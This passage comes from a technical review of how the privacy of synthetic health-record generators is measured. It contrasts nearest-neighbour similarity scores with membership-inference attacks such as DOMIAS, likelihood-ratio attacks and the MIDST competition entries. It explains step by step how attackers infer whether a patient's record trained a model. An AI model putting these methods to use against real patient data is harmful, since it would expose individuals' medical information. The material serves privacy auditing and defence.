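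Some papers report AA itself, for which 0.5 is ideal, and others report the gap, for which 0 is ideal, under nearly the same name. *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series* (2023) gives HALO, the next-event model, a score of 0.698 on MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital data. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, give it 0.006 on the same database. The 0.698 is an AA on held-out data and means that HALO's records were fairly easy to tell from real ones. The 0.006 is a gap and means that they were hardly any closer to training patients than to others. (The two groups also trained HALO on different parts of the database, measurements over time in one case and diagnosis codes in the other.)

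Even the ideal score of 0.5 is approximate. In the time-series paper, real MIMIC-III data scored 0.552 when used in place of synthetic data. In coded records, many patients have identical rows, and the formula counts a tie as 0, which lowers AA below 0.5 even without copying. The gap largely cancels these effects, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring privacy.

Jiang and colleagues treat a gap under 0.03 as acceptable, but a generator can stay under that threshold while copying many patients' records. Suppose it trains on 10,000 patients and produces 10,000 records, of which 400 are exact copies of different training patients and the other 9,600 are flawless new ones. The copies lower AA on the training data because each copied patient has a synthetic neighbour at distance zero, and because the copies also sit near other training patients. With no other ties, AA falls to about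 0.470 on the training data and stays at 0.5 on held-out data. The gap is just under 0.03, so the generator would pass despite having published 400 patients' records.

### How the choice of distance changes the answer

For records stored as rows of yes/no entries, the simplest distance is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Since each difference is 0 or 1, this equals the square root of the Hamming distance. Both distances give the same nearest neighbour, and so the same AA, but different NNDRs. If the nearest training record differs in 4 entries and the second nearest in 9, the NNDR is 4/9 (0.44) with Hamming distance and 2/3 (0.67) with Euclidean. When the rows hold counts, the two distances can also give different nearest neighbours. For example, two patients whose records differ only because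 one has diabetes recorded 12 times and the other twice are 1 apart by Hamming distance and 10 by Euclidean.

Both distances also make short records look close to every patient. An empty record is 30 codes away from a patient with 30 codes. A synthetic record that also has 30 codes, 14 of them shared with the patient, is 32 away, so the empty record counts as the closer match.

A single row per patient also loses the order of visits. Jiang and colleagues therefore line up two patients' visits in order, count the codes that appear in only one of each pair of visits, add the codes in any extra visits, and add 1 if the number of visits differs. This separates a patient who had depression before diabetes from one who had diabetes first, but it can miss a copy whose visits are shifted. Suppose a patient has three visits, for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, and the generator reproduces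 the record without the first visit. High blood pressure lines up with diabetes and depression with high blood pressure, so the distance is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. A stranger with three other diagnoses, one per visit, is also 6 away. On a single yes/no row, the incomplete copy would be 1 away and the stranger 6.

Tonekaboni and colleagues use a more flexible distance for sequences of events, a time-weighted version of the earth mover's distance:

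d(A, B) = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × c(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here c(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the difference in meaning between code i of record A and code j of record B, which Tonekaboni and colleagues get from MedBERT, a language model for health records. In the ordinary earth mover's distance, the weight Tᵢⱼ is how much of code i to pair with code j, and the minimum is the smallest total weighted difference over all ways of pairing up the two records. Tonekaboni and colleagues also make the weight depend on time, with a penalty of 1 for every hour between the two codes.

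One distance measure that combines time and meaning was tested on an invented record of a 76-year-old in intensive care whose urinary infection turns into sepsis. Replacing a drug with an equivalent one changed the distance less than replacing it with an irrelevant one, and the records of unrelated patients were further away still. The results depend on how heavily the measure weights differences in time relative to differences in meaning. If an hour's delay adds more to the distance, a faithful copy with shifted times looks less like a copy.

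Signals have the same problem with timing. A synthetic ECG might reproduce one patient's heartbeat exactly, but a tenth of a second late. The narrow spikes would no longer overlap, so a sample-by-sample comparison would give two mismatched spikes per beat, one from each trace. A flat line would give only one. By Euclidean distance, the flat line would therefore be closer to the patient's spikes than the delayed copy.

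Researchers get round this by comparing summaries. *SynEHRgy* (2024) reduces the first 48 hours of a hospital stay to each measurement's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, and takes the Euclidean distance between those. A heart rate that climbs steadily from 60 to 120 has the same summary as one that falls steadily from 120 to 60, although one patient is deteriorating and the other may be recovering. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) instead uses the generator's own compressed version of each patient, a list of 832 numbers. This handles shifts better if the model has learned to ignore them, but it misses any detail that the compressed version leaves out. The paper shows one randomly chosen synthetic patient beside the three nearest real ones for comparison by eye, but one patient is too few to find rare copies.

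Rounding also affects the results. Many companies sort numbers into bins before comparing them, so two blood pressures on either side of a boundary count as different, however close they are. Ganev and De Cristofaro tested this on simulated data with 25 columns. Their synthetic datasets were drawn directly from the underlying formula, so they could not leak anything. With the original numbers and Euclidean distance, these datasets passed the DCR and NNDR tests about 65% of the time. With bins and Hamming distance, they nearly always passed, apart from some erratic drops.

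### Five records at distance zero

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 synthetic patients whose distances to the nearest training record run from 2.01 to 12.00 in steps of 0.01, and we then swap the patients with the largest distances for exact copies of training records.

| | No copies | 5 copies | 49 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 7.00 | 6.95 | 6.51 |
| Fifth percentile | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.01 |
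| Records at distance 0 | 0 | 5 | 49 |

Five copies hardly change either summary, because the median depends on the 500th-smallest distance and the fifth percentile on the 50th. The fifth percentile reaches zero only once 50 records are copies. Five copies shift it by 0.05, less than the difference of about 0.07 that would typically arise by chance between two sets of 1,000 patients. If the generator's other records are slightly too far from real patients, as they often are, the dataset passes.

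Counting exact matches would catch these five, but a tiny change to each copy would bring the count back to zero. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) addresses this by reporting the share of near-duplicates alongside an average distance. A record counts as a near-duplicate if its distance to a real one is below 0.01 after rescaling. But the paper leaves out every categorical column, which in a hospital table would include the diagnoses.

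Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, 500 of whom came in for a check-up and have no codes in their records. A good generator produces an empty record about once in 200, so 1,000 synthetic patients would include about five. Each of these empty records is at distance zero from 500 real people, so its nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) is 0 divided by 0. None of the 500 is exposed, since removing any one of them from the training data would only change the rate of empty records from 0.500% to 0.499%.

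A DCR summary would be the same for the five empty records as for the five copies. *PSyGenTAB* calls exact replication of a patient's record the most severe possible privacy violation, which is true only of the copies. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) says that DCR averages over people when privacy has to protect each of them, and that it overstates the risk where real records naturally cluster. A held-out comparison solves the clustering problem, because about 0.5% of held-out patients would have empty records too, but it does much less about the averaging.

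Tonekaboni and colleagues encountered clustering in practice. The generated histories closest to real patients were short and consisted of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

### The case against similarity tests

Ganev and De Cristofaro first showed that a "synthetic" dataset copied exactly from the held-out data passes all three company tests, because its distances to the training data are the same as those of the held-out data. Releasing it would make half of the patients' records public. In another counterexample, they took every outlier in a set of simulated data points, moved each one very slightly, and added copies of one central point, five times as many as there were training records. This dataset also passed, because the copies dominated the averages.

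The tests also fail harmless data. The two researchers drew 1,000 datasets directly from the formula behind their simulated data, without showing the training records to any model, and only 274 passed all three tests. The DCR test alone passed 48% of the 1,000. About half should pass, because when the synthetic and held-out data are equally good samples from the same source, either is equally likely to have the lower fifth percentile. A perfect generator therefore fails DCR about half the time, and a generator can pass more reliably if all its records are slightly inaccurate.

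Their attacks target a different weakness, in services that let customers add records to a synthetic dataset and see its privacy scores. A customer who adds a named person's record and sees the share of exact matches rise knows that the person was in the training data. Two queries were enough to get every case right. A longer attack recovered the records of people the attacker knew nothing about. The attacker submitted a suspected outlier along with many copies of a common record whose distance from the training data was already known, so the summary score revealed the outlier's own distance. The attacker then changed one column at a time until that distance reached zero. Across five kinds of generator, trained on census-type tables and small images of digits, this attack reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers.

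That range reflects the scores more than the synthetic data. The attack also recovered about 79% of the training records in a small census table when the generator picked each column's value at random and so could not have memorised anyone. An attacker given a single synthetic dataset and its scores recovered only 8% to 17% of the outliers in that table, and at least two-thirds of the guesses were wrong. In the larger datasets, the same attacker recovered no outliers. A hospital that publishes a file and doesn't let outsiders test records of their choosing avoids most of this risk.

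Some companies delete any synthetic record that lies too close to a real one, but this can also leak information about patients. Deletion leaves a gap around each isolated patient, and an attacker with enough synthetic data can see the gaps. Ganev and De Cristofaro used them to locate every outlier in data with two columns, 84% of outliers with three columns and 1% with four. Searching without a target is hopeless in a health record with thousands of columns. But an attacker who has a target in mind, and can request records similar to the target's, could look for a gap there even with more than 100 columns.

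In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic datasets that pass nearest-neighbour tests are safe from membership inference. They trained three older types of generator on three public tables, two from censuses and one from a bank, and made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and table, every dataset passed the DCR, NNDR and exact-match tests. They then attacked 100 unusual people in each combination, with an attack that learns how the synthetic data change when the target is in the training set. In most combinations the AUROC was at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these people, and for some it was above 0.8. Only one combination had a sizeable share of datasets that failed the tests (12%), and there the attack did equally well on the datasets that passed and those that failed.

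Choosing unusual people could exaggerate the problem, so for one combination Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in the training set. The AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every dataset had passed the tests. For the other 800, the attack did little better than guessing. The attacker also had the target's full record, similar data and knowledge of how the generator was trained. Each person has more influence in a training set of 1,000 than in a hospital-wide database, though many disease cohorts are about that size.

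They repeated the exercise with two diffusion models for tables, training ten of each. All twenty synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. An attacker with only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of members in most datasets and more than 10% in some, without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. An attacker who also had the model's parameters did better. Attacks should be less successful when the average distance is higher, but the correlations between the two were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03. Each correlation is based on only ten datasets, so none is clearly different from zero.

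One person in Yao and colleagues' census data shows why distance can miss a leak. Of the 48,842 people in the table, only this person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets from a GAN trained with this record, and in none when the record was left out. An attacker could therefore almost always tell whether this person was in the training data (the AUROC was 0.94). But the synthetic people from Holland differed from the real one in other columns and were not the nearest synthetic records. The same could happen with a rare diagnosis, which is one entry among thousands in a health record. A researcher could write a test for unique values, but Yao and colleagues point out that leaks also come from combinations of values that nobody has thought to check.

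### What the tests are good for

Nearest-neighbour tests take little compute, since a researcher can calculate the distances once for a whole dataset. The attacks that Ganev and De Cristofaro used for comparison took between 1 and 124 hours for a single target, because they involve training hundreds of generators.

They also catch blatant copying, as even Yao and colleagues accept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) tested this by mixing known proportions of real training records into a harmless dataset. Their DCR score rose from about 0 to 1 as the share of leaked records went from none to all. This held for all three of their datasets, one of which contains hospital stays in Texas. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data.

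They also deliberately overtrained a generator that writes each row of a table one column at a time, predicting each value from the ones before it. On the Texas data its DCR score rose from about 0 to 0.48 while its exact-match score reached only 0.016, so measuring distance revealed near-copies that a search for identical rows would have missed. The smallest leak they mixed in was a fifth of the training set, or thousands of patients, so their experiment doesn't show whether the score would respond to a leak of only five patients.

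A bad result on this scale is reason enough for a hospital to stop a release before spending days running attacks. For smaller leaks, the individual distances are more useful than any summary of them. Someone can take the synthetic records closest to training records and check whether each match consists of codes that hundreds of patients share or a combination that only one patient has.

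## How does a membership-inference attack on a generator work?

A membership-inference attack scores one person at a time, whereas a nearest-neighbour test produces one result for a whole synthetic dataset. How the attacker calculates the score depends on whether they have only the synthetic records, reference data as well, or the generator itself.

Suppose a hospital has published 10,000 synthetic records, and an attacker wants to know whether the generator was trained on either of two people's records. The attacker already knows both records. One belongs to a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure, who resembles thousands of other patients and was not in the training data. The other belongs to a 34-year-old woman with a transplanted heart, whose record was in the training data.

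### Synthetic records only

A generator that has overfitted should produce extra records around the people it trained on. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, based their Monte Carlo attack on this idea. It counts the synthetic records near the target:

score(x) = (number of synthetic records within distance r of x) / (number of synthetic records)

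A higher score suggests that the target is a member. If r is too small, almost everyone scores zero, and if it is too large, the count includes synthetic patients who have little in common with the target. Euclidean distance worked much better after principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with a few combinations that capture most of the variation.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, avoided the radius by using the distance to the nearest synthetic record:

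score(x) = min d(x, s), over all synthetic records s

This attack measures the distance from a real person's record to the nearest synthetic record, and a lower score suggests that the person was in the training data. Distance to closest record (DCR) is measured in the opposite direction, from a synthetic record to the nearest real one.

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) was the first study of membership inference on generative models. In its attack, the attacker trains a second GAN on the synthetic records. The GAN's scoring network learns to recognise the kind of record that the hospital's generator produces, and the attacker then uses it to score the target's record.

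All these scores estimate how often the generator produces records like the target's, which depends mostly on how common such patients are. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 synthetic records lie within the radius of the man with high blood pressure, and 200 within the radius of the woman with the transplant. Their Monte Carlo scores are 0.30 and 0.02, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the man was in the training data. His score is high because the hospital has many patients like him.

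Another fault is that the ranking can change with the units, as Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*. Suppose the synthetic data have a density of 0.5 per unit where creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, is 1, and 0.1 per unit where it is 8. A patient at 1 then looks more likely to be a member than a patient at 8. An analyst might well convert such a skewed measurement to logarithms, which multiplies each density by the creatinine value and gives 0.5 and 0.8. The patient at 8 now looks more likely, although the data are the same.

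Weak attacks made synthetic data look safer than the data really were. Van Breugel and colleagues report that in a 2020 competition on synthetic patient data, each attacker did no better than guessing on at least half of the datasets.

### Adding real records for comparison

An attacker can use reference data to calibrate the score, or correct it for how typical the target is. The raw score reflects both how many real patients resemble the target and any extra output that the target's own record caused. The attacker estimates the first effect from the reference data and removes it, which leaves a better measure of the second.

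Chen and colleagues calibrate their distance with a second generator, which the attacker trains on the reference data. This generator can't have memorised the target's record, because the record isn't in those data. The calibrated score is the distance from the target's record to the nearest record produced by the hospital's generator, minus the distance to the nearest record produced by the attacker's.

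DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel and colleagues propose, uses a ratio. The attacker fits one density model to the synthetic records and another to the reference records, then divides:

score(x) = p_synthetic(x) / p_real(x)

The density of records around a person is the share of all records that fall in a small neighbourhood, divided by the size of that neighbourhood. The size is the same in both parts of the ratio, so it cancels and the attacker can divide the shares directly. For the two patients, with invented distances:

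| | Man with high blood pressure (not a member) | Woman with a transplant (a member) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest synthetic record | 2 | 4 |
| Distance to nearest record from the attacker's generator | 2 | 15 |
| Calibrated distance | 0 | −11 |
| Share of synthetic records nearby | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Share of real reference records nearby | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| DOMIAS ratio | 1.03 | 20 |

Both uncalibrated scores suggest that the man is more likely to have been in the training data, while both calibrated scores suggest the woman is. The generator produces people like him about as often as they occur in reality, but produces people like her twenty times as often as it should. The ratio also solves the problem with units, because converting creatinine to logarithms multiplies the real and synthetic densities by the same factor and so leaves it unchanged.

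*LOGAN* contains a related attack that skips the densities. The attacker trains a classifier to tell synthetic records from reference records, then runs the target through it. Given equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier would put the probability that a record is synthetic at

p_synthetic / (p_synthetic + p_real)

That is 0.02/0.021, or 0.95, for the woman and 0.30/0.59, or 0.51, for the man. In theory this attack ranks people exactly as DOMIAS does, but Hayes and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that a classifier can separate synthetic from real records by flaws throughout the synthetic data, such as implausible combinations of drugs, which don't help determine whether a real person's record was in the training data.

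Van Breugel and colleagues compared the attacks on a variational autoencoder for tables, trained on records from a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients. Half of the people they tested were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among the fifth of people each attack scored highest, 86% were members for DOMIAS, about 75% for the Monte Carlo attack and uncalibrated GAN-Leaks, 73% for LOGAN's classifier, and 57% for calibrated GAN-Leaks. Calibrated GAN-Leaks also uses reference data, but its score is noisy because it relies on a single nearest record in each of two samples.

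DOMIAS did even better on one small cluster of patients taking a particular kind of blood-pressure drug. Most of the other attacks did worse on this cluster than on everyone else, which would have made these patients look safer than average.

In further tests on Californian housing data, most of the improvement came from using the ratio. A neural density model helped further when there was enough data, but otherwise a simpler one did better. Larger training sets brought every attack's AUROC close to 0.5. With 500 training records, the attacks improved as the attacker got more synthetic data.

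The ratio is least reliable for unusual people. With 10,000 reference records, the attacker expects to find about 10 people like the woman. With 1,000, he expects one, and there is a 37% chance that he finds none and has to divide by zero. A high ratio also applies to a neighbourhood, not a person. If the generator overproduces young transplant patients because it memorised one of them, another who was never in the training data may score nearly as high. A smaller neighbourhood would separate the two but contain even fewer reference records.

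Reference data don't have to match the training data closely. In one experiment, the synthetic data described patients with diabetes, and including a small share of people without it in the reference data barely reduced the attack's success. On the housing data, an attacker who had no reference records and knew only the average and spread of local incomes still did better than one who used the synthetic density alone. Hospitals often publish similar summary figures.

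The attacks described so far only rank people, so a real attacker must choose a score above which to label someone a member of the training data. The attacker can also use reference data for this, by setting aside some reference records, scoring them and choosing a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. Since none of these people were in the training data, this keeps the false-positive rate near 1%, provided that the reference patients resemble the targets.

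### With the model itself

An attacker who has a diffusion model can test it on the task it was trained to do. He adds noise to the target's record, has the model predict the noise and measures the error:

loss(x) = (predicted noise − actual noise)², averaged over the columns

A lower loss suggests that a record was in the training data. In the earlier example, three patients had blood pressures of 120, 130 and 160. At a noise level of σ = 5, adding noise of −3 to the reading of 160 gives 157. A model that fits its training data perfectly returns 160, so it predicts noise of −3 and makes no error. If the training data had contained only the other two patients, the model would have returned 130, which implies noise of +27 and a squared error of 900.

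The earliest results on diffusion models came from images and looked alarming. In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, Hu and Pang (2023) trained several models on 1,000 photographs of faces. For one model, thresholding the loss identified 100% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They tested 1,000 non-members, so that rate allowed no false positives. Another attack, based on the probability that a diffusion model assigns to an image, identified 71% of members at the same rate.

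Those numbers are now of historical interest. The training set had only a thousand images, and training ran for up to 500,000 steps. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments on faces, copying began after about 300 steps per image, which would be 300,000 steps here. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but Hu and Pang also found that their attacks weakened as the training set grew.

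Attacks designed for image models did not transfer well to tables. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, tried SecMI, a leading one. SecMI uses the model to add a little noise to a record and remove it again, then measures how far the result is from where it started. On TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, it did little better than guessing. An attack using the plain loss did better, with an AUROC of 0.67 at moderately low noise. At the highest noise level they tried, its AUROC was 0.50, because so much noise hides the record completely.

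The loss also depends heavily on the random noise the attacker adds. For some draws the attack was no better than guessing, and for others it was fairly successful. Wu and colleagues therefore used 300 different draws at each of seven noise levels, giving 2,100 losses per record. They then trained a small neural network to predict membership from these losses, which required models whose members they already knew. Attackers usually train such models, called shadow models, themselves on reference data. The network raised the AUROC to 0.79. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 45% of members, up from 25% with a single draw.

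The same attack works without access to the hospital's model. The attacker trains his own diffusion model on the published synthetic records and uses it to calculate the losses. If the hospital's generator overproduced records like the woman's, the attacker's model will have trained on many of them, and its loss on her record will be low.

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, worked out what an attack should measure by starting from the perfect denoiser, and found that the loss doesn't capture how spread out the contributing training records are. For example, a man with a blood pressure of 125 who was not among the three training patients is exactly halfway between the patients at 120 and 130, so at σ = 5 the best guess for his blood pressure is 125. Judged by the loss, he looks as well remembered as the patient at 160, whose best guess is 160. But the guess of 125 is an average of two patients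 who are 10 units apart, whereas the guess of 160 comes almost entirely from one. *DIME* therefore adds a measure of this spread, which an attacker can estimate by changing the input slightly and seeing how much the output changes.

Do and Alabi tested the attack in August 2026 on five sets of images, none of them medical. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified up to three times as many members as the best earlier attacks, and it worked with as few as two queries to the model. The attacker needs to choose the noisy input and see the predicted noise, which a hospital that shares only synthetic records doesn't allow. Nobody has shown how well the method works on tables or ECGs, but it should be possible to test this because the underlying mathematics applies to any list of numbers.

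With a next-event model, the attacker can use the log-likelihood of a record, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its codes:

log p(record) = log p(code 1) + log p(code 2 | code 1) + log p(code 3 | codes 1 and 2) + …

HALO's developers used this score to pick out likely members. But each extra code lowers the score, so short, common records rank highest whether or not they were in the training data. Suppose one patient has two common codes with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. A second patient, who has Gaucher disease, has three codes with probabilities 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.0004. The attacker would pick the first patient as the likelier member. Yet 0.5 and 0.8 are suspiciously high probabilities for codes that follow such a rare diagnosis. A model that had never seen the second patient might have given those codes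 0.02 and 0.05, for a score of 0.000001. The second patient's record is therefore 400 times more probable under the hospital's model, while a common record would have about the same probability under both models.

### Training comparison models with and without the target

The likelihood-ratio attack applies this kind of calibration to each person individually. The attacker needs reference data, the target's record and enough knowledge of the hospital's generator to train similar ones. It takes five steps:

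1. Draw many random samples from the reference data and add the target's record to half of them.
2. Train a comparison model on each sample.
3. Measure the target's loss under every comparison model. This gives one list of losses from models that trained on the target and another from models that did not.
4. Fit a bell curve to each list.
5. Measure the target's loss under the hospital's model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve.

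Suppose that both the man and the woman have a loss of 0.25 under the hospital's model. A single threshold on the loss would have to accuse both or neither. The comparison models separate them:

| | Man with high blood pressure | Woman with a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the hospital's model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical loss when the target is in training | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Typical loss when the target is left out | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
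| Likelihood ratio | 0.98 | 28 |

The man's record is easy for every model to predict, because the other patients' records contain enough information to predict his. The woman's record is hard for models that have not trained on it, so a loss of 0.25 is strong evidence that the hospital's model did. Calibration matters most at low false-positive rates. Without it, the non-members whose records are easiest to predict rank as the most likely members, so the attacker can't flag anyone with confidence without flagging those non-members too.

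The attack also corrects for the influence of other people in the training data, to the extent that the comparison models can reproduce it. If every generator trained on this kind of hospital data overproduces young transplant patients, the comparison models trained without the woman will too, and her ratio will stay low. Yao and colleagues' attack on synthetic census data uses the same logic without access to the generator.

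Training all these models takes a lot of computation, but the same set can be used to test many target records. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, used a variant called RMIA, which compares the target's ratio with those of other records. They trained 16 comparison models and put each record into the training data of a random half of them, so every record had models trained with and without it. By contrast, the network that Wu and colleagues trained learns what members' losses look like in general. It has no information about how well other models fit a particular record, so it may still wrongly flag easy-to-fit records as members.

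### Tests on diffusion models for tables

The largest public test of these attacks was a competition that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026). The organisers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 rows from a Czech bank's records of about a million transactions, not on health data. Entrants developed their attacks on 30 models supplied with their full training data, and were ranked on 20 others whose training rows were secret. For each model, they had to score a list of transactions for membership, and exactly half of the transactions were members. The competition drew more than 700 submissions from 71 participants.

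Wu and colleagues won all four tracks. The table shows the share of members that the best attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 10%:

| What the attacker had | Model of one table | Model of several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its synthetic data | 46% | 35% |
| The synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

The "synthetic data only" attackers also had the other training sets supplied by the organisers, which gave them excellent reference data. A team that came second on the single-table track, with 22%, combined several of the scores described above, including DOMIAS, RMIA and distances to the nearest synthetic records.

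A false-positive rate of 10% is high for identifying individuals. If an attacker tested 10,000 people, of whom 100 were members, the winning attack would correctly flag 46 members and wrongly flag 990 other people, so only about 4% of those flagged would be members. The competition shows that these models leak membership information, but its scores don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

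Two later studies did measure the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. In October 2025, Cheng and Bahmani (2025), in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, attacked models trained on records of online shoppers and credit-card clients. In May 2026, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026), in *FERMI*, used the Czech bank data, grocery orders and Californian census records. None of these are health data either. In both studies the attacker had the model:

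| Data | Study | TabDDPM | TabDiff | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | Mahyar and colleagues | 26.6% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Grocery orders | Mahyar and colleagues | 63.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Census records | Mahyar and colleagues | 45.6% | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Online shoppers, 11,097 training rows | Cheng and Bahmani | 75.4% | – | 1.4% |
| Credit-card clients, 27,000 training rows | Cheng and Bahmani | 5.7% | – | 1.7% |
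| Credit-card clients, 11,097 training rows | Cheng and Bahmani | 94.4% | – | 1.3% |

TabDDPM and TabDiff work directly on the table's columns, while TabSyn works on a compressed version of each row. The figures from Mahyar and colleagues are averages over five models. They tested only 100 non-members per model, so a 1% false-positive rate means one non-member wrongly identified as a member.

Cheng and Bahmani gave their attacker a large advantage by training the attack network on 20% of the records with their true membership labels, from the same model that it then attacked. Someone attacking a hospital's model would not normally have those labels, so the highest figures are a better measure of how much the model retained than of how well a real attack would work. Even so, the drop from 94.4% to 5.7% is striking, because the larger training set was less than two and a half times the size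 of the smaller one.

The credit-card result also shows that AUROC, as an average, can hide an attack's weakness at low false-positive rates. With 27,000 training rows, the AUROC was 0.83, but the attack caught only 5.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% rate, which matters more to an attacker who needs to be sure, it caught 0.1% of members, no better than guessing. For the online shoppers, the AUROC was 0.97 and the attack still caught 55.8% of members at the 0.1% rate.

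Cheng and Bahmani adapted an attack from SecMI. When they added up the errors across columns, its results were close to guessing, as SecMI's were when Wu and colleagues used it. The adapted attack worked once a network was given the error in each column separately, because the model had overfitted some columns far more than others. A hospital that tests its generator using only the total error for each record could miss the same kind of leak.

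The attack was weaker without access to the model, but it still worked. On the census data, Mahyar and colleagues identified 45.6% of the records used to train TabDDPM at a 1% false-positive rate when they had access to the model, and 25.0% when they had only its synthetic records and reference data.

Another attack uses linked tables, which matter for hospitals because diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results usually sit in separate tables. The attacker knows only a single row about the target, but has reference data that include the linked tables. The attacker trains some comparison models on the single table and others on the joined tables, where members are easier to identify. A network then learns to convert losses from the single-table models into losses from the joined-table models. For TabDiff on census data, this raised the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive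 rate from 20.8% to 55.0%. An attacker with prescription records from one hospital's data breach could try the same approach on another hospital's patients.

TabSyn resisted every attack in these studies, which could mean that it leaks less or that nobody has found an attack that works on it. Mahyar and colleagues suggest that compressing each row removes details about individuals. But TabSyn did copy training rows in Fang and colleagues' experiments, so compression doesn't always prevent memorisation. Zamanlooy and colleagues say that developing strong attacks on models like TabSyn is still an open problem. The low figures in the table are therefore weak evidence that TabSyn is safe.

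### A test on hospital records

Zhumagambetov and colleagues ran many of these attacks on generators of intensive-care time series. Zamanlooy and colleagues tested diffusion models that generate tables, using just over 100,000 records of people with diabetes from 130 US hospitals. The records had 47 columns, and each generator was normally trained on 10,000 of them. They compared the results with those for the Czech bank transactions. Because they measured success at a 10% false-positive rate, their results are better evidence of what raises or lowers the risk than of how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence.

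Longer training made the attacks more successful, even after the quality of the synthetic data had largely levelled off. Larger training sets made them much less successful. Publishing more synthetic records helped attackers who didn't have the model, most of all when the training set was small and the hospital released ten times as many records as it had trained on. For TabDiff, the share of synthetic records that were closer to training patients than to held-out patients stayed near its ideal value, even as the attacks' success changed a great deal.

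The winning MIDST attack caught nearly as many members with one shadow model as with the full set, a difference of less than three percentage points. It also worked well when the attacker's records were poor copies of the real data. In one version, Zamanlooy and colleagues shuffled each column separately, which kept the right number of people of each age and with each test result but broke the link between a person's age and their result. An attacker could build records like these from published summary tables. However, the attack failed on the diabetes data when the shadow models were much smaller than the hospital's, so keeping the model's size secret might offer some protection.

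Calibration helped less on hospital records than the heart-failure results would suggest. When Zamanlooy and colleagues tested the parts of the combined attack separately, distances to synthetic records were enough to identify members of the diabetes data, using a classifier that had learned from a shadow model which distances indicated membership. The DOMIAS and RMIA scores were ineffective on their own. DOMIAS may have done badly because density is hard to estimate with 47 columns. On the bank data, only the combination worked well. Running only DOMIAS on the diabetes records, or only the distance attack on the bank data, would therefore have made the data look safe.

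## What have audits of synthetic health records found?

Developers of health-record generators usually test their own models for privacy and have nearly always reported that attackers do little better than guess. medGAN, which brought GANs to patient records in 2017, already came with a privacy audit, according to a comparison of earlier work in Masud and Hasan (2026), *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*. Yan and colleagues' 2022 benchmark of GANs likewise classed even the worst membership inference score as low.

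These results are hard to combine, because developers rarely run the same test.

### Four tests with one name

Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, compared the tests that developers published with four prominent next-event models. Three of the four developers tested attribute inference, two reported nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy and only one tested identity disclosure. All four reported membership inference, and every result was within one percentage point of guessing:

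| Generator | Data | What the attack measures | Who it labels a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | MIMIC-III | How well a second model, trained on the synthetic records, predicts the target's visits | Anyone a trained classifier scores highly | AUROC 0.505 |
| HALO | MIMIC-III and a private dataset | Codes that differ, visit by visit | The closest half | 50.1% correct for outpatients, 49.2% for inpatients |
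| CEHR-GPT | Private | Differences in age, sex, race and codes, with one row per patient | Anyone at a distance below 5 | 49.97% correct |
| RawMed | MIMIC-IV and eICU | Differences in the text of the hospital's tables, position by position | Anyone below an unpublished threshold | 49.8% and 49.7% correct |

The attacks in these four audits can give different results for the same pair of records, so the audits don't all confirm the same finding. Suppose a patient has a diagnosis of diabetes at one visit and of kidney disease at the next, and the generator produces a patient of the same age, sex and race with the two visits swapped. CEHR-GPT's test ignores the order of events, so the distance is 0 and the synthetic record counts as an exact match. HALO's test compares the records visit by visit and counts two differing codes at each visit, for a distance of 4.

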